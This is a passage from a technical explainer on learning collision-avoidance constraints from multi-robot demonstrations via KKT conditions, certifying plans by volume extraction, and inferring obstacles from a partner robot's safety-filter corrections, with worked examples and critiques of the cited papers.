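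The guarantee holds even when the recordings contain very little information, but it then covers few plans. Suppose the required gap d is 2 metres and the robots' goals are at 0 and 5 metres. Both robots stand at their goals, so every d from 0 to 5 is consistent with the recording. A plan that keeps them 6 metres apart is guaranteed safe. A plan with a gap of 3 metres is also safe, but the observer cannot certify it, and cannot certify any plan as unsafe. The relaxation has the same effect because it keeps too many values of θ. This can only shrink the guaranteed-safe and guaranteed-unsafe sets, so the theorem still holds.

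The proof depends entirely on θ* being in the consistent parameter set. This holds only if the observer knows the costs and dynamics, the recordings are exact local equilibria, and the assumed family of shapes includes the true one.

If the rule is a minimum distance d and the robots obey it, an observer who assumes the wrong cost may overestimate d but can't underestimate it. A positive multiplier sets the estimate equal to the smallest recorded gap, which is never below the required one. For example, suppose the required gap is 2 and the robots stand at their true goals, −1 and 3. An observer who believes that the goals are 0 and 1 finds positive multipliers, infers that d is 4, and so wrongly rejects a plan with a gap of 3.

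With a box, however, assuming the wrong cost can make the learned constraint unsafe. Suppose the robots that were 3 metres apart horizontally and 0.5 vertically must avoid a box with a true half-width of 3 and half-height of 2. An observer with the wrong cost may attribute the push to the top face and conclude that the half-height is 0.5. The observer would then accept a plan in which one robot passes 1 metre above the other, well inside the forbidden box.

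### What the simulations recovered

In most of the simulations, each agent minimises the sum of its squared steps, which favours short paths at an even pace. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses the same kind of cost and notes that it is common in constraint learning. Zhang and colleagues report that in the following tests their program recovered the constraint from computed equilibria.

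| Simulated agents | Unknown constraint | Recordings | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 point masses | ellipse | 1 | 0.2 s |
| 2 point masses | four-sided polygon | 2 | 54.86 s |
| 2 point masses | velocity-dependent zone | 1 | 0.12 s |
| 2 wheeled robots | minimum and maximum distance | 1 | 0.02 s |
| 3 quadcopters | minimum distances | 1 | 0.2 s |
| 4 quadcopters | box | 1 | 1.67 s |

The elliptical constraint requires 4Δx² + Δy² ≥ 49, where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the agents. The forbidden zone therefore extends 3.5 units to each side and 7 units up and down. A recording can determine the ellipse's shape but not the numbers 4, 1 and 49 separately, because doubling all of them leaves the ellipse unchanged. The polygonal constraint took far longer to recover than any other, probably because the directions of its faces were unknown as well as their offsets.

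The velocity-dependent zone has the form

‖Δp + τ · Δv‖² ≥ θ,

where Δp is one agent's position relative to the other and Δv its relative velocity. In the test, τ was 1 and θ was 2. The left side is the squared distance that will separate the agents τ seconds from now if neither changes speed or direction. This rule isn't enough by itself. If two agents are 1 metre apart and closing at 3 metres per second, they will have passed through each other a second later and be 2 metres apart, which satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining it with an ordinary minimum distance.

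The program located every face of the box from the recording of four quadcopters. When the team used a recording of only two, some faces never affected the motion, so the program could not locate them.

### Three quadcopters and two single-agent baselines

In the test with three quadcopters, each aircraft has 12 state variables and its own minimum distance, set by a parameter of 6, 8 or 9. Zhang and colleagues call these parameters radii, but their published formula uses them as squared distances, so the minimum distances would be about 2.4, 2.8 and 3. They report that their program recovered all three parameters exactly.

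The value of 6 for Quadcopter 1 is doubtful. Both of its partners require more separation than it does, so its own constraint is never active. Any value up to 8 would fit the recording equally well, so if the solver returned the correct value of 6, the data did not determine that choice. In the workshop version, the team ran two similar tests with three agents, using radii of 4, 5 and 6 in one and 6, 7 and 8 in the other. The program recovered the two larger radii each time, and the team explained that the trajectory could not reveal the smallest.

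The team also applied the single-agent method of Chou and colleagues to quadcopter 2, treating the other two as moving obstacles with no constraints of their own. It failed to recover the 8 and left a stationarity error of 1.8, which would mean that a perfectly optimal aircraft was flying suboptimally. Zhang and colleagues explain that quadcopter 2 keeps a gap of 8 from one neighbour and 9 from the other. If its parameter were 9, it would have broken its own rule near quadcopter 1. If it were 8, its extra distance from quadcopter 3 would be unexplained. (The appendix attaches these two consequences to the wrong values.)

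The published equations don't fully support this account. They test each agent with the others' trajectories held fixed, as the baseline does for quadcopter 2. If the recording is an exact equilibrium, a parameter of 8 should satisfy quadcopter 2's conditions with no error, because quadcopter 3 maintains the gap of 9 on its own. The 1.8 may have arisen because the simulation made each aircraft respect its neighbours' rules as well as its own. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the single-agent method than it looks. The example on the line is a stronger argument, because an observer who ignores robot 1's constraint cannot explain why that robot stands at −0.5.

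A second baseline adds up all the agents' costs and treats the group as a single agent. Its stationarity error was 2.5 on two agents that swap places, one of which must keep a distance of 1 and the other √2. The line example explains this failure. The agent that must keep the larger distance does all the avoiding, as robot 2 does when the robots are at 0 and 2. A single planner minimising the total cost would have moved both robots, to −0.5 and 1.5, so the actual positions look suboptimal under this baseline.

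### Up to 100 agents

For minimum distances between point masses, Gurobi needed 0.03 seconds with 2 agents, 0.16 with 10, 0.22 with 20, 2.87 with 30 and 6.24 with 100. For boxes, it needed 0.06 seconds with 2 agents, 0.59 with 4 and 5.37 with 10. The 100-agent problem with 20 time steps has 198,000 distance conditions, since each agent has one for every other agent at every step. The 10-agent problem with boxes has only 1,800 such conditions but took almost as long, largely because the solver has to choose among four faces in each.

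These times show that the program can handle large groups, but they don't show that one recording is enough to determine 100 parameters. The agents started at random points on a circle of radius 200, and their parameters ranged upwards from 1, so many of the pairs had no reason to come close to their limits. The agent with a parameter of 1 is in the same situation as quadcopter 1, because every other agent requires more space.

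### Unknown costs and the wrong family of shapes

In one appendix experiment, the observer doesn't fully know the two agents' costs, because each cost contains an unknown weight on the second agent's squared steps. The true weight is 0.73. The agents move under a constraint whose boundary is a fourth-degree curve with one unknown parameter. The program recovered the constraint in 0.03 seconds.

Not knowing the weight in the agents' costs is a mild form of uncertainty. The agents control their velocity directly and each time step lasts half a second, so an agent's control action is twice its step. The cost also includes the squared control, which is therefore 4 times the squared step. With a weight of 0.73 on its squared steps, the second agent minimises 4.73 times their sum. Any other positive weight would change only this multiple, and the agent would move in exactly the same way. In the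 first agent's cost, the weight applies to a quantity that the first agent cannot influence. The trajectory therefore contains no information about the weight, and the observer doesn't need any, because the cost favours a short, even path whatever the weight is.

Chou and colleagues showed in 2020 that the range of behaviour the unknown cost allows matters more than the number of unknown weights. They gave the same demonstrations to two observers. The first had 20 unknown weights, all of them positive, so every possible cost favoured short paths, and it recovered the obstacle completely. The second had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative. It learned nothing, because an agent that likes long paths would take a detour even with no obstacle there. The same difficulty arises on a road when a driver may enjoy leaving a large gap.

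The observer can also assume the wrong family of shapes. Zhang and colleagues used a bicycle model to simulate two vehicles that avoid each other's elliptical zones, then gave the recording to an observer that assumed the zones were made of boxes. The observer can add boxes until the stationarity error is small enough. Three boxes reduced the error to zero and approximated the ellipse reasonably well.

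Even with zero error, the guarantee still does not hold. A finite number of boxes cannot form an ellipse, so the true constraint is not in the family and the proof does not apply. The boxes account for the motion where the vehicles touched the ellipse, but the recording provides no check on them elsewhere, so a plan that passes through a different part of the zone may be unsafe. Chou and colleagues warn of the same problem when an observer stops adding shapes too early.

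### Real robots and approximate equilibria

Two wheeled robots repeatedly swapped places along a diagonal of the laboratory floor. In one test, each had to keep a minimum distance from the other, with a parameter of 0.55. In another, each had to stay out of a box around the other. The program recovered the minimum distance in 0.03 seconds by minimising the total stationarity error over three recordings. It was less accurate with the box, which the team attributes to suboptimal motion. The team also planned new motions that were safe for every box size it could not rule out, and these still kept the robots apart.

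Those plans worked, but the theorem does not cover them. The inattentive driver who stopped at 4.8 metres produced no stationarity error and made the inferred gap too large. A lapse can also make it too small. If the robots on the line must stay 2 metres apart and robot 1 carelessly stops at −0.4 while robot 2 is at 1.5, the conditions hold exactly with d = 1.9. The observer would then certify a plan with a gap of 1.95 metres, which is below the 2-metre minimum.

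Zhang and colleagues' relaxation is sensitive to such lapses. It allows errors in stationarity but still requires the recording to satisfy the inferred constraint at every instant. If the robots should stay 0.55 metres apart and a recording contains one moment at 0.50, the inferred distance can't exceed 0.50. Complementary slackness must also hold exactly. If the recorded distances during a close pass are 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57, only the moment at 0.55 can have a positive multiplier, and any push at the other two counts as error. Chou and colleagues' 2020 version avoids this second difficulty by relaxing complementary slackness as well as stationarity.

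*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026), a later paper by the same team, gives some idea of how large the errors can be, though only for single agents. Its observer doesn't know the dynamics either, and fits a model of them to one demonstration before minimising the stationarity error. The program found the true value of 64 exactly for a simulated quadcopter, 0.048 instead of 0.04 for a swimming robot, and −2.98 instead of −3 for a running robot.

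The estimation error was much larger for a walking robot called BlockedAnt. Its true limit was a wall at −3, but the program placed it at −2.05. The team notes that this robot's demonstrations also had larger KKT errors, which were some warning that the estimate might be wrong. The mistake was on the cautious side, since a robot that stops at −2.05 never reaches the wall. By contrast, the careless robot on the line had zero KKT error but an unsafe estimate.

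## Checking a plan when the demonstrations leave the constraint uncertain

Demonstrations often fit a range of parameter values, but a planner still has to decide which motions to allow. Suppose the centres of two robots on a line must stay at least d metres apart. The robots touch when their centres are 2 metres apart, so the observer knows that d is at least 2. In the only recording, both robots stand at their goals with their centres 3 metres apart, so d could be any value from 2 to 3.

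| Planned gap | If d = 2 | If d = 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | safe | safe | guaranteed safe |
| 2 or more, but under 3 | safe | unsafe | undecided |
| under 2 | unsafe | unsafe | guaranteed unsafe |

A cautious planner rejects an undecided plan and accepts a longer route.

When only one distance is unknown, planning for the largest value consistent with the demonstrations is enough. With several unknown parameters, there may be no single worst case. Suppose the demonstrations fit two possible keep-out boxes. One extends 3 metres to each side and 1 metre up and down, and the other 1 metre to each side and 3 metres up and down. A planner could stay safe by avoiding a box that extends 3 metres in every direction, but it would then reject a position 2 metres across and 2 metres up, which both candidates allow. Zhang and colleagues instead check plans against the whole set of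 parameters consistent with the demonstrations, using two procedures they call volume extraction.

### A box of trajectories around a plan

The first procedure takes a queried plan ξ_q and finds the nearest trajectory that some consistent parameter value forbids:

ε = minimum of ‖ξ − ξ_q‖∞ over ξ and θ, subject to g(ξ, θ) > 0 and θ in the consistent parameter set.

The norm ‖·‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, where the coordinates are every agent's states and control actions at every time step. Any trajectory that differs from the plan by less than ε in every coordinate is therefore safe under all the consistent values. These trajectories form a box with half-width ε around the plan. The minimisation includes the KKT conditions of the recordings as constraints, so the solver doesn't have to list the consistent values.

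Suppose a plan puts the robots at 0 and 4 metres, and the strictest rule consistent with the demonstrations requires a gap of 3 metres. There is 1 metre to spare. Both robots can move, and they use up that metre if each moves half a metre towards the other, so ε is 0.5. The box contains every arrangement with robot 1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and robot 2 between 3.5 and 4.5, all with a gap of more than 3 metres. Setting ε to the full metre would wrongly include robots at 0.9 and 3.1, which are only 2.2 metres apart.

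For a planned gap of 2.5, ε is zero because d = 3 forbids the plan. To find plans that are certainly unsafe, the observer reverses the condition and looks for the nearest trajectory that some consistent value of d allows. A planned gap of 1 becomes a gap of 2 if each robot shifts half a metre away from the other, so the box of guaranteed unsafe trajectories around that plan also has a radius of 0.5.

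Each box covers only a small part of the guaranteed safe set. Robots at 1 and 5 also have a gap of 4, but they lie outside the box around 0 and 4, so the observer has to query more plans and combine the boxes. Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling safe trajectories close to the demonstrations. In their test with a polygonal keep-out zone, a trajectory for two agents over 20 time steps has 240 coordinates, and a large change in any one of them puts a plan outside the box. The moment with the smallest safety margin sets the tolerance for the whole motion, even at times when the agents are far apart.

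The minimisation also leaves out the robots' dynamics. A trajectory in the box satisfies the collision-avoidance constraint, but the robots may be unable to follow it, so the planner has to enforce the dynamics separately.

### Removing parameter values

The second procedure takes a queried parameter value θ_q and finds the distance r to the nearest value consistent with the recordings. The observer can then discard the whole box of values closer to θ_q than r, because none of them is consistent.

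Suppose the observer starts with every d from 2 to 10. A query at 5 finds that the nearest consistent value is 3, which removes the values between 3 and 7. A query at 8 removes the rest of the values above 3. An observer who stops after the first query still has to allow for d = 10, and will demand a gap of 10 metres. Stopping early therefore makes the plans more cautious but never unsafe. (The published theorem subtracts the boxes from the consistent set itself, which they don't overlap. The useful step is to subtract them from the values that seemed possible at the start.)

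Zhang and colleagues recommend this version for line-of-sight constraints, which require a robot to keep another robot inside a cone around its own direction of travel. One unknown parameter sets the width of the cone. In their simulation it was 0.1, which allowed the other robot to be at most about 6 degrees to either side. The constraint multiplies positions by velocities, which makes searching over trajectories awkward, but it is linear in the unknown parameter.

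### Planning by random sampling

A planner can use the boxes directly, by comparing the coordinates of a proposed motion with those of each box. It can also skip the boxes and test each proposal against the recordings. Zhang and colleagues do this with model predictive path integral control, a planning method that improves a motion by random trial. The planner starts with a nominal sequence of control actions and repeats four steps:

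1. Add random noise to the nominal actions to get a batch of samples, and calculate the trajectory that each one produces.
2. For each trajectory, ask the solver for a consistent parameter value that forbids it.
3. If there is one, add the size of the violation to the trajectory's cost.
4. Average the sampled actions, giving exponentially more weight to those with a lower total, and use the result as the new nominal sequence.

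In a simulated test, two agents had to stay 5 units apart while swapping places. The planner had to plan a swap along a horizontal line from one recording of a swap along a diagonal. It ran 70 rounds of 16 samples each, and the resulting motion kept the agents the required distance apart. The solver took 293 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per check. Zhang and colleagues note that checking against boxes is generally much faster.

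The averaging step can turn safe samples into an unsafe plan. If one sample passes to the left of the other robot and another passes to the right, their average may go straight through it. The penalty in step 3 is also finite, so a trajectory with a small violation can still have a large weight if it scores well otherwise. The final plan therefore needs its own check, and it is guaranteed safe only if it satisfies the constraint for every parameter value consistent with the demonstrations.

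### One estimate against all the consistent values

One simulation compared this cautious approach with planning on a single estimate of the constraint. In the demonstration, two agents each had to stay out of a box around the other. Their motion touched the left, top and right edges of the box but not the bottom edge, which was at −4.5. The single estimate put the bottom edge at −3, and a plan that relied on it passed through the strip between −4.5 and −3, violating the true constraint. The plan from volume extraction was safe.

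The plan was certain to be safe, but it only reproduced the recorded motion. The example also compares volume extraction with a careless choice of estimate. Only one edge of the box was unknown, so a planner that assumed the largest box consistent with the demonstrations would have been safe too.

For the two wheeled robots in the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues planned two new motions with each learned constraint, the minimum distance and the box. The robots' routes crossed in one motion, and in the other the robots swapped places along nearly the same diagonal as in the recordings. All four planned motions were safe. In further tests with a learned line-of-sight constraint, a pursuing robot kept a leader in view while the leader followed a half-circle or a wave. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few trials. A planner that failed half the time would still have a one-in-sixteen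 chance of producing four safe motions in four tries.

The exact check can also fail on recordings from real robots. If no parameter value satisfies the KKT conditions exactly, the solver can't find a consistent value that forbids a plan, so every plan passes, including a head-on collision. The observer therefore has to accept values that leave some stationarity error and decide how much to allow. Too small a tolerance may exclude the true value, and the theorem gives no way to choose the tolerance.

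### Learning a penalty instead

Another way to plan from recordings is to learn what the agents want and let them keep apart because closeness is costly. Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, describe such an inverse game. Each vehicle's cost is a weighted sum of five terms, for its goal, speed, turning, acceleration and closeness to others, and the observer infers the weights. Zhang and colleagues compared their own method with an earlier version of this one, in which each agent's cost was

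ordinary cost − w · (sum over time of log ‖p₁ − p₂‖²),

with a single unknown weight w. The simulated agents that produced the recordings obeyed a fixed minimum distance. Over 100 demonstrations with different starts and goals, the learned penalty led to plans that broke this minimum 36 percent of the time, while the learned constraint never did. The penalty method took 69 milliseconds on average and the constraint method 99.

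The car example explains the violations. A lead car stands at 8 metres, and a follower who wants to be at 10 stops at 5. An observer who attributes this to the logarithmic penalty sets the slope of the total cost to zero and finds

w = (goal − x) · (8 − x) = 5 · 3 = 15.

The penalty and a 3-metre rule both fit the recording exactly, but they disagree about drivers with other goals.

| Follower's goal | Gap under a 3-metre rule | Gap under the learned penalty |
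|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 10 (the recording) | 3 | 3 |
| 14 | 3 | 1.9 |

A driver with a more distant goal gains more by moving forward, so they accept a smaller gap. The penalty becomes infinite only when the distance reaches zero, so it doesn't enforce any minimum above zero. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the minimum distance was 7 and the inferred weight was 2.51, but a penalty with that weight doesn't enforce a distance of 7.

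The 36 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the form of the penalty. The recordings came from agents with a hard minimum distance, which only the constraint-based model could represent. A penalty of −w · log(‖p₁ − p₂‖² − d²) becomes infinite at distance d, so a plan that starts with the agents further apart could not bring them closer than d. But the observer would then have to infer d, which is itself constraint learning. The comparison is good evidence against using this particular penalty to enforce a minimum distance. It provides little evidence about how well cost-based methods predict behaviour, which is their main purpose.

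### The case for inferring costs

Cost-based inverse games can work with poorer data. Peters and colleagues treat the true trajectory as unknown and estimate it together with the cost weights, so their method doesn't need recorded control actions or even speeds. They compared this with an older approach that first smooths the recording, then holds it fixed while minimising the error in the KKT conditions. Across 880 simulated recordings with varying noise, the joint estimate never produced costs that made the game ill-conditioned, and so useless for planning. The older approach did so in 104 cases, and in 218 when the speeds were missing.

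Zhang and colleagues also hold the recording fixed when they fit a constraint to imperfect data, so noise may cause similar problems for their method. However, the simulated vehicles in Peters and colleagues' test minimised the same kind of penalty that the observer assumed. This favoured cost learning, just as the 100-demonstration test favoured constraint learning. Peters and colleagues also measured errors in weights and positions, not violations of a minimum distance.

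A planner can also use inferred costs to predict what other drivers will do next, which it can't do from a minimum distance alone. In a simulation of five cars on a highway, Peters and colleagues' program repeatedly used the last 5 seconds of observations to predict the next 10.

People don't play exact equilibria, and some cost-based methods allow for this. Mehr, Wang and Schwager (2021), in *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games*, assume that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its expected cost rises. Their model treats an unusually close pass as improbable, whereas a constraint method treats it as an upper limit on the inferred minimum distance. On recorded traffic, their model predicted drivers more accurately than methods that model each driver separately. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory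 Planning*, add that interaction strength changes with distance. Their planner infers the cost weights from the trajectories and a map, and follows learned behaviour more closely when the risk is high.

Agents may also still be learning about one another. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) considers two cars at an intersection, neither of which knows how aggressive the other is. If each assumes that the other already knows its intentions, it misreads the other's hesitation and may cause a collision. The paper's algorithm estimates both the other car's objective and what that car has learned so far. Constraint learning has the same weakness, since it assumes that the agents have already reached an equilibrium.

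A merging car could use both approaches, predicting the other drivers' actions from their inferred cost functions and then checking its own plan against a learned constraint.

### Accepting a small probability of violation

A planner that must satisfy every consistent value may find no acceptable route. A chance constraint is less strict. It requires only that

probability that g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ,

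where δ is the risk that the planner accepts. If the observer thinks that every d between 2 and 3 is equally likely, a planned gap of 2.9 is safe with a probability of 90 percent. That is enough when δ is 0.1 but not when it is 0.05, which requires a gap of 2.95.

This 90 percent describes the observer's uncertainty about a fixed rule, and it doesn't mean that nine runs out of ten will be safe. If the true d is 2.95, every run with a gap of 2.9 breaks the rule.

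The observer may not know the form of the constraint either. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it can represent an unknown g without assuming a box or an ellipse. At each point it gives an estimate of g and a standard deviation, which is usually smaller near the data. If the estimate is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the point is safe with a probability of about 93 percent. Far from the data, the estimate and standard deviation depend mostly on what the observer assumed about g beforehand.

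Chou, Wang and Berenson proposed learning constraints in this way in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning From Demonstrations* (2022), for single agents in fixed surroundings. Zhang and colleagues list extending the method to interacting agents as future work. The extension would address the error they risk by approximating an ellipse with boxes, but it would replace a guarantee with a probability that is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it.

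The risk level also needs to be defined for the whole motion. If a plan has a 5 percent risk of violating the constraint at each of 20 time steps and the risks are independent, the risk of at least one violation is about 64 percent. When the only unknown is one fixed distance, the risks are not independent, and the total risk can be as low as 5 percent.

### What each certificate covers and presumes

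| Check | What it establishes | What it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Every exactly consistent value allows the plan | The plan satisfies the true constraint | Known costs and dynamics, exact local equilibria, a family of shapes that includes the true one |
| The plan lies in an extracted box | The same, for every trajectory in the box | The same |
| Every value within an error tolerance allows the plan | The plan satisfies the constraint under all the values kept | The true value is among them |
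| The plan minimises a cost with a learned logarithmic penalty | No minimum distance | The agents make the same trade-offs in the new task |
| The plan satisfies a chance constraint | The constraint holds with the chosen probability | An accurate probability model, including its assumptions about places without data |

All of these checks apply to a joint trajectory, so they also assume that the other agents follow the plan. The box around positions 0 and 4 allows each robot an error of up to half a metre. If robot 2 drives to 2.5 while robot 1 stays at 0, the gap is 2.5 and the plan's certificate no longer applies. Protecting against anything the other agent might do requires a worst-case reachability check.

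## Roped quadruped robots: inferring an obstacle from a partner's corrected action

The methods so far fit a constraint to complete recordings, but two robots carrying a sofa can't wait until the motion is over. If only the rear robot knows of an obstacle, the front one has to learn about it before reaching it, possibly without a radio link. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li, Qu and Tomlin, April 2026) shows how the front robot can do this from a single action of its partner. Each robot runs a safety filter, which changes an intended action only as much as safety requires, and the change indicates where the obstacle is.

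Bujarbaruah, Stürz and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Environment Constraints in Collaborative Robotics*, had tried a simpler version in simulation, with two robots carrying a rigid rod. The follower normally applied half the leader's force. Near an obstacle, it added a push whose strength depended on its distance from the obstacle. The leader knew this formula, estimated the follower's force from the rod's motion, and used the difference from the normal force to locate the obstacle. Over 100 trials, the robots completed the task 86 percent of the time if they swapped roles near obstacles, and 24 percent if they didn't. Without inference, every trial ended in a collision. Swapping helped because the leader could infer only one point of an obstacle at a time, while the robot next to the obstacle could see more of it.

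Nguyen and colleagues replace the fixed formula with a safety filter, so the partner can intend any action as long as the observer knows which one.

### Direction first, then distance

Suppose the obstacle is a disc with centre θ and radius r, and the barrier function is h(s) = ‖s − θ‖² − r², where s is the robot's position. The filter uses a version of the barrier condition for discrete time steps:

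h(s_next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(s_now).

The decay rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction by which the robot may reduce h in one step.

A robot on a line stands at −3, and an obstacle of radius 1 is centred at 0. For simplicity, the robot chooses its next position directly. At −3, h is 9 − 1 = 8, so with γ = 0.5, h must be at least 4 after the step. The robot must therefore stay at least √5, or about 2.236, from the obstacle's centre. It intends to reach −1, but the filter stops it at about −2.236.

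The partner knows all these numbers except the obstacle's position. Under the stationarity condition, the correction equals a positive multiplier times the slope of h, which points away from the obstacle's centre. Here the correction is −1.236, which is to the left, so the obstacle lies to the right of −2.236.

The active barrier condition gives the distance. Let t be the distance from the stopping point to the centre. Before the step, the robot was 0.764 further away. The filter changes the action no more than it has to, so the condition holds with equality:

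t² − 1 = 0.5 · [(t + 0.764)² − 1]

0.5t² − 0.764t − 0.792 = 0.

The roots are 2.236 and −0.708. Only the positive root puts the obstacle on the correct side, and it gives −2.236 + 2.236 = 0.

In the plane, write n for the arrow of length 1 in the direction of the correction, and e for s_now − s_next. Then

γt² − 2(1 − γ)(e · n)t − (1 − γ)‖e‖² − γr² = 0, and θ = s_next − t · n.

The first coefficient is positive and the last is negative, so there is exactly one positive root. The formula does not include the size of the correction. A robot that intended to reach −2 would also have stopped at −2.236, and its partner would have inferred the same obstacle.

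The robots in the paper control their acceleration, which complicates a barrier on position in continuous time. In discrete time, an acceleration u held for a step of length Δt moves the next position by ½Δt² · u, so the same algebra applies after a change of units. But with steps of a tenth of a second, an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared moves the next position by only 5 millimetres, so a fast robot may be unable to brake as hard as the filter requires.

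### When one correction is enough

Nguyen and colleagues give three conditions under which a single observation determines k unknown numbers, at least locally:

1. The constraint is active, with a positive multiplier.
2. The robot's controls can move it in at least k independent directions.
3. The slope of the barrier function changes with the unknown numbers in at least k independent ways. Formally, the matrix of mixed second derivatives of h, with respect to s and θ, has rank k or more.

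The centre of a disc on the floor has two coordinates, so k is 2. A robot on rails fails the second condition because it can only brake or accelerate, and it would brake the same way whether an obstacle was 1 metre to the left of the track or 1 metre to the right. The third condition always holds for a disc, because the slope points away from the centre. For discs, and for ellipses of known shape, the answer is also globally unique.

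These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the earlier example of a follower whose filter limits its speed behind a parked car, h is 8 − d − x. The slope of h doesn't depend on d, so the third condition fails, but the observer could still find d = 3 from the active inequality alone.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in time. With a plain distance constraint, the robot at −3 could have gone all the way to −1, the edge of the obstacle, without correction, and its partner would have learned nothing. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, explain that a plain distance constraint has no effect on a planner until the obstacle is within reach of the planned motion. A barrier condition with a small γ acts earlier. But if γ is too small, the robot may have no permitted action, and if it is too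 large, the condition may never become active. For a pair of robots, γ also determines how early the correction warns the uninformed robot.

### A taut rope

The robots must also stay in formation, so the distance between them must be between d − ε and d + ε. Both robots know these limits. If the formation limit and the obstacle constrain a robot at the same time, its total correction is the sum of two corrections, one for each constraint, and its partner observes only the total.

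In the plane, the problem then has four unknowns: the obstacle's two coordinates and two multipliers, one for each push. Stationarity gives two equations, and the active barrier condition gives a third. The taut rope adds no equation for the obstacle because the partner already has both robots' positions, so one degree of freedom remains.

The robot in the example starts at (−3, 0) on a floor plan and stops at (−2.236, 0), with its partner directly below it on the map at the end of a taut rope. Its planned position was (−1, 0.5), so the correction is 1.236 to the left and 0.5 down. If the rope accounts for the whole downward part, the obstacle is at (0, 0). If the rope didn't pull, the formula puts the obstacle at (−0.24, 0.81). Other strengths of pull give other positions, and together these positions form a curve of possible obstacle locations.

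To choose one, Nguyen and colleagues collect the unknowns in a vector x and minimise

½‖F(x)‖² + ½μ‖x − x₀‖²,

where F contains the errors in the three equations. The second term, the regularisation, favours solutions close to a starting guess x₀, which comes from the closed-form formula without the rope. Newton's method then looks for the minimum step by step. The paper proves that the slope of this sum goes to zero if μ is large enough.

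That theorem guarantees a solution to the regularised problem, but that solution may not give the obstacle's true position. In the example, the starting point x₀ places the obstacle at (−0.24, 0.81). If x₀ also sets the rope's multiplier to zero and the obstacle's multiplier to the matching value, it satisfies all three equations exactly. Both terms are then zero, and the method stays at x₀ even if the true obstacle is at (0, 0).

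In a test with both constraints active, the method did better than this, finding the obstacle from most starting guesses. The theorem doesn't explain that success, which may depend on the layout. As a precaution, the robots ignore very small corrections and any that the formation limit alone explains.

### Taking turns, and a margin as long as the rope

To obey the formation limits, each robot has to predict where the others will be after the next step. It can't do that if each of them is avoiding obstacles that only it knows about. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the robots take turns demonstrating, and every robot must know whose turn it is. At each time step, the demonstrator acts on everything it knows, while the others act only on obstacles that the whole team knows about. If the demonstrator's filtered action differs from its nominal one, the others infer the obstacle and add it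 to their maps.

This leaves the learners unprotected until they have seen a correction. To protect them, the demonstrator uses a larger radius, r + d + ε instead of r. With an obstacle of radius r = 1 metre and a rope that allows d = 2 metres, the demonstrator stays at least 3 metres from the centre. Every partner is within 2 metres of the demonstrator, and therefore at least 1 metre from the centre, even if it has not yet inferred the obstacle. The safety theorem guarantees that no robot enters an obstacle if all of them start in formation and outside the enlarged radius of every obstacle.

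The proof has a gap because it assumes that the demonstrating robot always keeps the enlarged distance, which a robot can do only if it knows about the obstacle. When an uninformed robot demonstrates, the informed one also ignores the obstacle because the rest of the team doesn't know about it yet, so both may drift inside the 3-metre limit. This can happen even after a full round of turns, because partners learn nothing from a demonstrator that is still too far from the obstacle for its filter to intervene. The drift between turns is small when time steps are short, but a complete proof would have to add it to the margin.

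The margin also keeps the team from using narrow openings. If two such obstacles stand side by side, a demonstrator that keeps 3 metres from both centres can pass between them only if the free space is at least 4 metres wide, twice the length of the rope.

A separate rule keeps different teams apart. Each team treats the other as a moving obstacle and assumes it will approach at its maximum speed, v_max, during the next time step, Δt. In the simpler of two versions, this adds Δt · v_max to the safety radius. With a maximum speed of 1 metre per second and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the radius grows by 10 centimetres. In a simulation, two teams of two crossed diagonally, and the team that reached the middle later gave way.

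The engineer sets both this separation and the formation limits in advance, so the coupled constraints in this case are all known from the start. One robot infers from its partner only the position of an obstacle that the partner knows about.

### One hundred simulated runs

In each of 100 simulated runs, a team of two crossed a floor with two or three randomly placed obstacles. Nguyen and colleagues compared their inference with action matching, which runs the filter for different obstacle positions and keeps the position whose filtered action is closest to the observed one. They also replaced the barrier condition with a plain distance constraint. The table gives averages per run.

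| Avoidance rule | Inference | Obstacles found | False obstacles | Position error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | KKT conditions | 90% | 0 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Barrier condition | Action matching | 80% | 7.4 | 1.497 | 0.4 |
| Plain distance | KKT conditions | 19% | 0 | 0.002 | 5.6 |
| Plain distance | Action matching | 0% | 0 | none found | 6.7 |

The avoidance rule affected how many obstacles the robots found more than the inference method did. With a plain distance constraint, the demonstrator often started to avoid an obstacle only after its partner had hit it. The inference method had more effect on accuracy. Action matching found most obstacles but also added more than seven per run that did not exist, each of which closes off free floor.

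The team limited action matching's optimiser to 100 iterations so that it could run in real time, which put the method at a disadvantage. The method may also get stuck when the guessed obstacle is too far away to affect the predicted action, like the observer of the parked car who started from d = 1. In the test with both constraints active, action matching reached the obstacle's true position only when its initial guess was very close.

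An obstacle that the robots never found may not have been dangerous, because a route that stays well clear of it produces no correction. The collisions are harder to explain, because the safety theorem would rule out all of them. An average of 0.1 means that at least a few occurred, so either some runs did not meet the theorem's conditions or the gap in the proof allowed collisions. The enlarged radius should also protect a partner under a plain distance constraint, as long as the demonstrator can stop in time. Since there were more than five collisions per run with that constraint, the robots either did not keep the full margin or could not brake soon enough.

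Teams of three and four robots also found and avoided their obstacles in one simulation each.

### Two Unitree Go2 robots

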